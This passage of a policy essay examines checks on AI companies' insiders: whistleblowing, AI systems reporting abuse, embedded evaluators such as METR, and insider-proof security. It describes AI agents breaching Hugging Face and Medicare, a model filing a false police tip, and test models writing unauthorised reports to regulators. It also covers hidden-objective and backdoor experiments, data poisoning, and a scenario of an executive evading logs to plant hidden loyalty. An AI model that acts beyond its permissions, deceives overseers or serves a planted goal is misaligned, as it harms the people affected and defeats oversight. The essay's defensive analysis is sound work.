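Limiting reports to authorities removes most of that risk. The engineer can describe the account, say who owns it and explain that its use isn't logged, without sending anyone the weights.

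She does need to be careful about trade secrets. Since 2016 a federal law has protected people who disclose them in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. Reporting a danger that breaks no law isn't covered, so she could still face a lawsuit over any trade secrets in her report. Congress could fix this by extending the protection to reports of serious dangers.

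Government offices can also leak information or be hacked. LawAI recommends designating an office used to handling sensitive information securely. Employees would then also know whom to contact. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and directs officials to consider security and trade secrets before sharing the reports.

Companies may also worry that employees will misunderstand what they see. The executive's account might be part of an authorised test whose logs the engineer isn't allowed to see, in which case an investigation would waste the company's time and might damage an innocent person's reputation. But under SB 53 the engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger, and an investigator can ask for the missing logs before the company accuses or punishes anyone. If the logs exist, the matter should end quickly.

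Financial regulation offers some evidence that whistleblowers can be worth this trouble. Bullock and Arnold report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers between 2012 and mid-2025. It pays only for information that leads to a successful case, so those tips were useful. The total doesn't show how many other tips were wrong, and fraud is easier to define than a dangerous use of AI.

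A report may achieve nothing if the authority that receives it lacks the power to act. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

### When the authority is the problem

Suppose the unlogged account belongs to a federal intelligence agency instead of an executive. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and no part of the law applies where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the engineer reports the account to a federal authority, her report may reach the officials who asked for the account, and California's attorney general may have no power over those officials if she reports it to him instead.

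The federal bill is better here because a whistleblower could tell any member of Congress, including one from the opposition. That would help only if the member could act on the information. Senator Wyden, for example, couldn't tell the public what he knew about the NSA.

The EU Directive allows people to go public when they have good reason to think an authority is colluding in the wrongdoing. But it doesn't override rules on classified information, and the AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence or national security. Gitau and colleagues propose a similar right for the United States that also excludes classified information. This exclusion keeps weapon designs from being published, but it also lets the government remove the protection by classifying the evidence.

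A workable compromise would give a whistleblower several recipients who don't answer to one another, such as a state attorney general, an inspector general and legislators from both parties. At least one should have clearance to see classified evidence and the power to make a public finding about misconduct without publishing the technical details. This would make it much harder for one corrupt official to suppress a report. It would also create a few more targets for spies, so each recipient should get only what it needs to investigate.

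### Reports by AI systems

If AI agents manage a company's accounts, engineers might never see the executive's accounts. One response is to have AI systems report serious abuse themselves. They could be present wherever the work happens, and they have no equity or visa to lose. Executives who now worry that their staff will report abuse would have to worry about AI systems reporting it too.

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in invented situations where it found evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as faked drug trial results. When it had access to email and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to rule out unauthorised reports to outsiders for now, because their judgement isn't reliable enough and mistakes could be serious. They can still object or refuse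 to continue.

Anthropic's caution is reasonable, because even a very accurate model would raise many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month, and ten involve serious abuse. If the agents catch nine of those and wrongly flag one honest task in 100,000, they will produce nine true reports and about 100 false ones each month. Some of the false reports would come from tests, because safety teams often invent crimes to see how a model behaves.

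Sending all 109 reports to the police would be unfair to the people accused, and the police would soon learn to ignore such reports. But a small independent team could check them in a month. An imperfect reporter can therefore be useful if the reports go to the right recipient.

Outsiders could also manipulate the system. A rival might plant forged emails in a company's files so that the company's agents report a crime that never happened. A thief might get an agent to send him a network plan by persuading it that the plan was evidence and that his address belonged to a regulator. To prevent such theft, the company could let agents send only short reports, without attachments, to one fixed address.

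The holder is harder to guard against because whoever trains a model can train it not to report them. The executive in the example uses a model without guardrails, which is especially unlikely to report him. A separate system that looked for accounts without logs would be more likely to catch him, if he couldn't alter it.

Ordinary users have the strongest reason to object to chatbots reporting them. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and many would stop if they might be reported. Some would switch to an open model with no reporting. A government could also extend a list of reportable offences from planning a coup to organising a protest, and then use a safeguard against abuse of power to find its opponents.

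These objections are much weaker for agents working inside an AI company, where staff already expect monitoring. A trial could start there, with a short list of offences such as secretly changing a model or disabling its logs. Reports should go to people outside management's control, who would check them before telling anyone else. The law would also have to protect the evidence, because whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation but don't stop a company from deleting an AI system's report or retraining the model that wrote it.

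## Scrutiny by outside evaluators

*Outside scrutiny* means authorised access for people the holder doesn't command. A company can invite them in to look for problems, whereas a whistleblower usually comes across a problem by accident and risks her job to report it. An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's inside an AI company. In security terms she is an insider, because she has a login that she could misuse or a hacker could steal. But the chief executive can't order her to drop a question or reward her with a promotion if she does.

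The US officials who reviewed models in 2026 could also decide who got to use them, but evaluators such as METR can only investigate and report what they find. The evaluators' value therefore depends on how freely they can do both.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways and dependent on it in others.

AI companies generally choose their own evaluators, so they can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. That standard is fair for an established profession,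 but few people know how to evaluate AI models, and many of them know each other. METR's writing about Anthropic is better evidence of how independent it is than the location of its offices.

Payment is less of a problem in METR's case, because it is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot. But according to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably pay for the models itself for a while if a company withdrew the free use.

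Restricted access can limit outside evaluators more than financial ties do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that they took no payment for it. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July and left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI selected the transcripts they read, so even careful investigators could have missed anything OpenAI didn't hand over.

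An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if the company can first remove the evidence or delay the report until nobody needs it. If the company can end her access at any time, she may soften a finding to keep it, although she has some leverage because she can tell the public if the company does so.

### Anthropic's arrangement and OpenAI's

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic has given them equipment and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants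 s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
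|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Donors pay METR, and AI companies give it free use of models | The same for METR; the other three have their own funding |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Risk assessments, without a veto by Anthropic | Their own findings, though OpenAI can request a delay |
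| Who may redact | Anthropic, narrowly | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can end the access | Presumably Anthropic | Presumably OpenAI |

Anthropic has given one group, METR, broad access, while OpenAI has divided the work among four. Four assessors are harder to influence than one, and they can compare findings if their agreements allow it. But none of them would examine a subject that OpenAI left out of all four scopes. Under Anthropic's arrangement, a blind spot at METR would go uncorrected. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

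Independence from the company under review isn't quite enough either. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That would rule out an obvious conflict, but it would still let a rival of that company own part of the evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic, so OpenAI's main rival owns part of it.

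The comparison with banks makes both companies look more tightly supervised than they are. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because the law requires their presence. Gyges complains that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He wrote a month before the company announced its terms, which let METR publish without a veto, but METR still can't stop a training run or insist on staying. Its only sanction is publicity, which works if customers, investors or legislators take notice.

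### Why depth of access matters

Many outside evaluations have examined a model rather than the company that runs it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models for dangers such as deception and hacking skill. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that compared it with earlier OpenAI models and with versions saved before its release. Such tests can show what a model does when asked questions, but not which executives use it without a log, and they may miss a goal that somebody has trained the model to hide.

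An experiment from 2025 shows how much an auditor's access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted a goal in a model and asked other researchers to find it. The goal was to please *reward models*, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training, even where their preferences were silly. The researchers planted it in three steps:

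1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit some of these biases. It began to exploit others that it had only read about, so it seemed to have picked up a general goal and not just a set of habits.
3. They trained it not to reveal the goal when people asked.

Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send requests and read the answers, as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious documents and questioned the model in unusual ways. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret.

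One failure is weak evidence that shallow access can't work, since the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The task was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the training data included documents that described the biases outright. An executive who wanted a model to be secretly loyal to her would try to avoid leaving such obvious evidence, and might delete the training examples afterwards. Auditors who arrived after training could then have the model's weights but no training documents to search. Apollo Research argues for outside assessments of training runs, which could let auditors see the examples before anyone deleted them.

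So "employee-like access" could mean different things. Many employees of an AI company can't reach the weights or the full training data, and an evaluator with only their permissions might do little better than the fourth team. Unlike a customer, she could still read internal messages and ask the engineers what they were doing.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic have been more critical of the company's arguments than of its conclusions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed about the risk but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff, and in summarising one question it had counted a missing response as a no. METR based its own view partly on tests it had run. It expected Anthropic to change the public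 version of the report in response.

The August report raised a more important disagreement, over how to describe the amount AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

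The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure Anthropic was of it, and nobody outside could have worked out either from the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

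METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. It worked from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the six-person arrangement began, using internal training data, unreleased models' scores and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores the figure was 1.9, but equally reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called this estimate subjective.

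Brinsa also reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Someone had to check the company's impressions because an engineer who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for the computers to run it, or may find that the idea was no good.

Outside scrutiny has also improved security at both companies. METR lists two exercises in which evaluators spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's internal monitoring of its AI agents, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October. In each, the evaluators found vulnerabilities they described as novel. A criminal or a dishonest insider could have exploited such vulnerabilities, so finding them lowers the risk from both.

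METR has agreed each time that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, so it has not yet had to tell the company that a model is too dangerous to keep using. A company finds it much easier to welcome an evaluator who wants a better argument than one who wants it to stop using a model.

### The redactions

For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the material had commercial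 value and could have sped up competitors' research.

Withholding this evidence is partly good security. A graph of training results could show rivals which change had worked, and if they sped up, the race would intensify. But other AI companies would benefit most from such a graph, so withholding it protects Anthropic's profits as well as the public. The public can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable.

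The redactions also weakened the check, mainly because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR writes that much of it had several plausible readings and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. An economist or a rival's engineer might have known which reading was best, but neither could see the data. METR says the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

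People accept a financial auditor's short opinion without seeing every invoice because accountants have agreed rules for reaching it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no such rules. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks the evidence should be public so that people can develop standards by arguing about it. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own view, and people in her position don't usually ask the public to trust them less. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as evaluators' access.

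METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on what was missing, which limits the damage. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, unlike readers of the security section of Anthropic's August report.

On balance, the public was better off with METR's redacted assessment than with Anthropic's account alone, because the assessment revealed a discrepancy that Anthropic hadn't pointed out. The redactions would be easier to accept if they were temporary. Training methods lose value as the field advances, so Anthropic could promise to release the missing evidence after a year. Alternatively, it could show the evidence now to a second evaluator, who would say whether METR had read it fairly. The terms announced in October are supposed to allow only narrow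 redactions. If METR's next report is as heavily redacted, that will be a stronger sign that the company is protecting itself.

### The cost of more access

Every person with deep access to a model gives thieves another possible way in, and evaluators are attractive targets because they work with several companies. METR has handled models or confidential information from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Someone who broke into its systems might get secrets from all of these companies.

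Criminals have already targeted at least one outside evaluator. METR (2026) describes two incidents in its own security that it considers near misses. In one, in March 2026, a researcher put an AI-written app on the internet with a flaw that silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the app, asked an AI agent running there for its API key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work uses so much computing that the theft didn't stand out.

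In the second incident, somebody warned METR in May that hackers, apparently after money, were targeting it and might want access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weak points. In the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database through a faulty web tool, and the database contained some output from non-public models that shouldn't have been there. The hackers probed the tool but, as far as METR can tell, didn't find the fault. An independent security researcher found and reported it. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal ones.

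METR also limits what its own staff know. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff working on an unreleased model use a codename for it that hides even which company made it (METR, 2026). This protects the companies, but it also means fewer people at METR can check a colleague's conclusions.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person with deep access has an independent 0.1% chance a year of letting a thief in, through a bribe, a hacked laptop or a mistake. If 400 employees have such access, adding six evaluators raises the yearly chance of a theft from 33.0% to 33.4%. If only 20 employees have it, the same six raise the chance from 2.0% to 2.6%. The increase is about half a percentage point either way. But the evaluators are worth much more in the small project, where few other people could notice an abuse, so the projects that managers call too sensitive for outsiders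 are often the kind that need them most.

The security risk also depends on what the evaluators can do. Someone who reads logs and interviews staff doesn't need to be able to copy the weights. Auditors looking for a hidden goal may need to examine the weights, but they can do so on the company's machines, without taking anything away. Anthropic decided to supply METR's team with equipment and a place to work, which should reduce the risk because less of Anthropic's material has to pass through METR's own network.

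### Late disclosures

A company that investigates itself also decides when to tell the people it has harmed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". METR's investigators worked inside OpenAI between June and September, but they were investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

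The following month Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The public learned of the case in October, when Anthropic described a series of unintended actions by its models on real websites. OpenAI was slow to publish other cases too. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June.

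A company can have a good reason to delay telling the public. It may not yet know what happened, and an early announcement could point attackers to a hole that is still open. Neither reason justifies keeping the news from the victim, who has to close the hole and can't do so without knowing about it. The company could have told the Australian government privately without revealing anything to attackers.

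Some of the delay in reporting may have come from slow detection, which the police also complained about. Outside evaluators can speed up detection even before they find anything themselves. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth hacking incident only while collecting material for METR.

Once a company knows of a breach, an evaluator helps only if she is allowed to tell someone. Amodei promised in September that embedded evaluators' tasks would include reporting incidents, but he set no deadline and didn't say who should receive the reports. If an evaluator has to wait for her next risk assessment and then for the company's redactions, she could easily take longer to report a breach than OpenAI took to tell Australia. Her agreement could instead let her inform the victim directly if the company hasn't done so within, say, three days of confirming the breach. She would need to give only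 the time, the system affected and a contact at the company, none of which would help anyone steal a model.

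## Security that also restrains insiders

An evaluator who wants to know what a company's leaders did with a model needs a record that nobody has edited. Ordinary security doesn't guarantee one, because it checks whether the person making a request has permission, and a chief executive usually has permission for everything. But a company can build controls that apply to the chief executive too, and most of them also make theft harder.

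### Vodafone Greece

In 2004 and 2005 somebody tapped the phones of more than 100 people on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister, several other ministers and the mayor of Athens. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

The intruders used a tapping system that was already in Vodafone's telephone switches. Ericsson, which made the switches, had designed it so that police with a warrant could listen to suspects. One part of the system copied calls. A separate part let staff enter the warrants and recorded every tap, so that an auditor could compare the taps with the warrants. Vodafone had received the copying part in a software update but hadn't bought the part that kept the records. The intruders' software switched on the copying directly and sent the copied calls to prepaid phones.

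The intruders' software also altered the switches' checks, so an engineer who checked a switch for software changes got a false result. Vodafone found the intrusion only because the intruders botched an update in January 2005 and some text messages stopped arriving. The company then removed the software before the police could use it to trace anyone, and later wiped some of its access logs while upgrading its servers.

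An AI company that keeps a guardrail-free model for safety tests has built a powerful tool for lawful use. The company should have record-keeping in place before anyone can use the tool, and keep a copy of the records where the tool's users can't reach it. It also shouldn't rely on a machine to report whether someone has tampered with it.

### Dividing the power to act

*Separation of duties* means no one person can carry out a sensitive task from start to finish. At an AI company, one team might choose the training data, another run the training and a third decide whether to release the model. An engineer who wanted to plant something in the model would then need help from other teams. The measure fails if all three teams obey the executive who wants the change, or if copies of one obedient AI system do all three jobs. Forethought therefore wants different human teams to control different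 stages of development even after AI can do all the work.

Unlike separation of duties, which limits what people can do, compartmentalisation limits what they know. IAPS recommends compartments for the teams that filter training data, so that no insider learns how to get past every filter. It concedes that this concentrates power among the few researchers who know the whole process. A company could reduce that problem by giving an independent reviewer read-only access to everything.

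*Multi-party authorisation* is a system-enforced rule that sensitive actions need approval from two or more people. It stops an executive acting alone as well as a thief acting alone. But an administrator who can add himself to the list of approvers, or switch the rule off, can still act alone. Changing the rule should therefore require at least as many approvals as the actions it covers.

The best-known rule of this kind protects American nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon. Two people must be present, and each must be able to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. In the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another control centre.

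The two-person rule restrains the crews but not the president, who can order a launch alone. The officers check whether the order is authentic, but they don't judge whether it is wise. In 1973 an Air Force major, Harold Hering, asked during his training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force later discharged him. An AI company that copied the nuclear system would restrain its engineers but not its chief executive.

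A missile launch is also rare, and the officer who turns the key knows what it will do. Staff at an AI company may send a model millions of requests a day, too many for two people to approve each one. Someone who approves a training job with a million examples can't see what it will do to the model. Approval therefore works best for a few major actions, such as copying weights, removing guardrails, switching off logs or releasing a model. For everything else, the company has to rely mainly on review and records.

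### Reviewing code and data

Many software companies already require a second engineer to read each change to important code before it takes effect. This catches honest mistakes as well as crude sabotage, so it would be worth doing even if every insider were trustworthy.

Human reviewers may not have enough time to check every change, however. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which uses published documents to model a typical AI company whose AI agents write code. They also point out that reviewers judge one change at a time, so someone could loosen a company's security through twenty small changes that each look reasonable.

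Training data is harder to review than code, because a little bad data can do a lot of damage. IAPS cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in models of several sizes. Suppose a company trains a very large model on 100 trillion tokens and its filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get the same amount past the filter, an attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only about three of every million tokens in the training data.

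Some poisoned data also looks harmless to a reviewer who knows what to look for. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

Companies should still keep records of where each batch of data came from and who changed it. A reviewer can't tell from these records which batch is bad, but if the model later behaves strangely, an investigator can use them to find out who supplied the data. IAPS also suggests storing the training data itself on write-once drives, so that nobody can alter it later.

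### Monitored access and tamper-evident logs

Forethought suggests that companies could avoid training guardrail-free models. That would be the safest choice, but Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both use such models in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A request for one therefore isn't suspicious in itself. Researchers can also produce one during ordinary work, because almost any further training can weaken a model's refusals.

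The company can instead let people use guardrail-free models only through an interface that logs every request, and only for a stated purpose and a limited time. Somebody outside the user's chain of command should read the logs. The measure fails if nobody reads them or if people can bypass the interface. When contractors gained access to Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web.

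An executive who can't avoid the log might try to edit it afterwards. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone alters Tuesday's entry, the code computed from it no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code from Tuesday onwards, so the company should send the latest code every hour to several outside parties, which could include an embedded assessor. The codes reveal nothing about the entries, so sending them out doesn't help a thief. An investigator who later gets the log can check it against them.

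This method can't reveal requests that never entered the log. To find those, the company can compare the log with a record that the model's users don't control, such as the data centre's measurements of computing use. If the processors ran for 1,000 hours and the logged requests account for only 940, somebody has to explain the other 60. An executive could probably still hide a few unlogged questions, but not a large project.

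### Fingerprints and their limits

A *hash function* calculates a file's fingerprint. For a model with only four weights, a simple hash function could start with a total of zero. For each weight in turn, it would multiply the total by 7, add the weight, divide the result by 101 and keep the remainder as the new total. The last total is the fingerprint.

| Weights | Running total after each weight | Fingerprint |
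|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 22, 57, 98 | 98 |
| 3, 1, 5, 2 | 3, 22, 58, 4 | 4 |

Raising one weight by 1 changes the fingerprint from 98 to 4. If a bank wrote down 98 when it approved the model and now gets 4, it knows it has a different file. This check protects against a *model swap*, in which somebody replaces the approved weights.

A forger could easily fool the bank in this example, because the weights 3, 1, 5 and −5 also produce 98. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

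Now suppose a chief executive has someone change the third weight from 4 to 5 on Monday, and the company takes its first fingerprint on Tuesday. The fingerprint is 4, and every later check also gives 4. The fingerprints match because nobody has changed the file since Tuesday, and comparing them can't detect Monday's change.

Taking fingerprints during training doesn't solve this, because training is supposed to change the weights, so there is, as IAPS puts it, no stable reference to check against. A changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the model has learned some chemistry or a loyalty to the chief executive.

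The company can take fingerprints of what goes into training, including the starting weights, code and data. If it can also make training exactly repeatable, an auditor can rerun part of it and check whether she gets the same weights. If somebody secretly interfered with one of 100 equal stretches of training, an auditor who reran ten random stretches would have a 10% chance of including that one. Rerunning all 100 would find the interference but cost about as much as the original training. Even a full rerun would miss poisoned documents in the official data, because it would use the same documents. IAPS says that repeatable training needs more research, and that storing a full record of every training step would probably take too much space.

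### A chief executive tries to get round the controls

Suppose a company has all these measures, and a regulator is investigating its chief executive. He wants to use a model without guardrails to break into the regulator's email, and to leave no record of doing so. He also wants the company's next model to subtly favour him when officials and investors ask it for advice.

| What he does | How the controls respond | Result |
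|---|---|---|
| Asks for an account without a log | This needs two approvals, and the approver who answers to the board refuses | Stopped, with a record of the request |
| Asks for logged access, claiming that he wants to test the model's hacking skills | The approvers agree, because testers often ask for this | Recorded, but the reviewer may miss it if he disguises the target |
| Has an engineer retrain a research copy until it stops refusing | The copy stays on the company's servers and works only through the logged interface | Recorded |
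| Sends 300 documents to the data team through a friendly supplier | They look harmless, and the filter lets them through | Missed, although the data records name the supplier |
| Waits for the company to train, test and release the model | It passes its tests, and every fingerprint matches the one taken after training | Missed |
| Lets outside auditors examine the weights and training data, as the rules require | They may find the loyalty or ask about the supplier | Possibly caught |

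The controls work much better against the secret account than against the hidden change. To get the account, he has to ask for the log to be switched off, and that request is easy to notice and refuse. The hidden change looks like ordinary work at every step. Tests of behaviour alone can miss a planted loyalty, because the model may act normally until it meets a situation the testers didn't think of.

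He still needs someone to write the 300 documents and the supplier to send them. If he asks the company's own AI agents to write them, the request goes into the log and the agents may refuse. A company that wants to prevent hidden changes should therefore take particular care to check data that arrives outside the usual channels, especially if an executive asked for it.

### If he can dismiss the approvers

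If the approver refuses the chief executive the secret account, he could fire her the next day for some unrelated reason and appoint a friend. Once the friend and the other approver both approve the account, the system switches off the log, as it was designed to do.

To prevent this, the company could let only the independent directors remove an approver, make new approvers wait 30 days before they can approve the most sensitive actions, and automatically alert the outside parties as soon as anyone changes the list. The chief executive could still try to have her removed, but he would have to persuade the directors and then wait a month before a replacement could approve the account. During that month, people outside the company would know that he had asked for an unlogged account and that the woman who refused him had lost her job.

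These rules don't help if the leader also controls the board. Forethought expects safeguards to be harder for a powerful leader to remove if they are well established and barely slow anyone's work, since he then has no good excuse for removing them. Safeguards written into a customer contract are even harder to remove, because the customer has to agree.

A government that holds a powerful model has the same problem. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. That September a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials who had sued. An inspector general could be a useful approver for a government AI project, but some approvers should answer to Congress or the courts instead of the president.

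### What companies promise

In October 2024 Anthropic published plans to restrict its own staff's access to model weights under ASL-3, the security standard it was preparing for more dangerous models. Access would be temporary and require multi-party authorisation, and staff would have to provide a justification and use a hardware key each time.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before first applying it to a model. The change excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

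Anthropic's policy called an insider "sophisticated" if they had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. This included ordinary engineers with the right permissions, and presumably the chief executive. The security standard excluded them and covered only insiders who had no such access and couldn't request it. There was a reasonable case for the exclusion, since people who need the weights for their work are very hard to stop, and Anthropic may have worried more about terrorists at the time. But it means that the company could meet its standard without being able to stop the insiders best placed to steal or alter a model.

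Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections and makes much more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. One is that once AI dramatically speeds up AI research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use its systems to do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

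That is the right standard, but Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It does plan to keep logs of all its own critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training that conflicts with its published constitution for Claude. This would make a hidden change easier to discover, but the company doesn't promise that its chief executive would be unable to make one.

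Anthropic's reason for not committing alone is that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That is a serious argument against pausing alone but a weak one against controls on executives. Anthropic wouldn't fall behind OpenAI by logging its chief executive's requests or requiring independent approval before he could use a model without guardrails.

By Anthropic's own account, that point has come. The company announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a document dated the day before said Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, although Anthropic was uncertain about this. The two statements are consistent because the announcement was based on expectations of future models.

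Anthropic's risk reports have begun to cover deliberate tampering. Its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 left out threats that depend on people intending harm. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" was low. The argument for this claim takes up less than a page, compared with about twelve for the argument that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The short argument may be correct, but outsiders have very little evidence of their own about what Anthropic's executives could do to a model.

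The chief executive also has a lot of influence over how the policy works. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, approve the risk reports and propose policy changes, which the board must approve. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, which is a useful check. Staff can also report violations, and a report about the officer must go to at least one board member. The policy has no such requirement for reports about the chief executive.

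A policy of this kind lasts only until the company changes it. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

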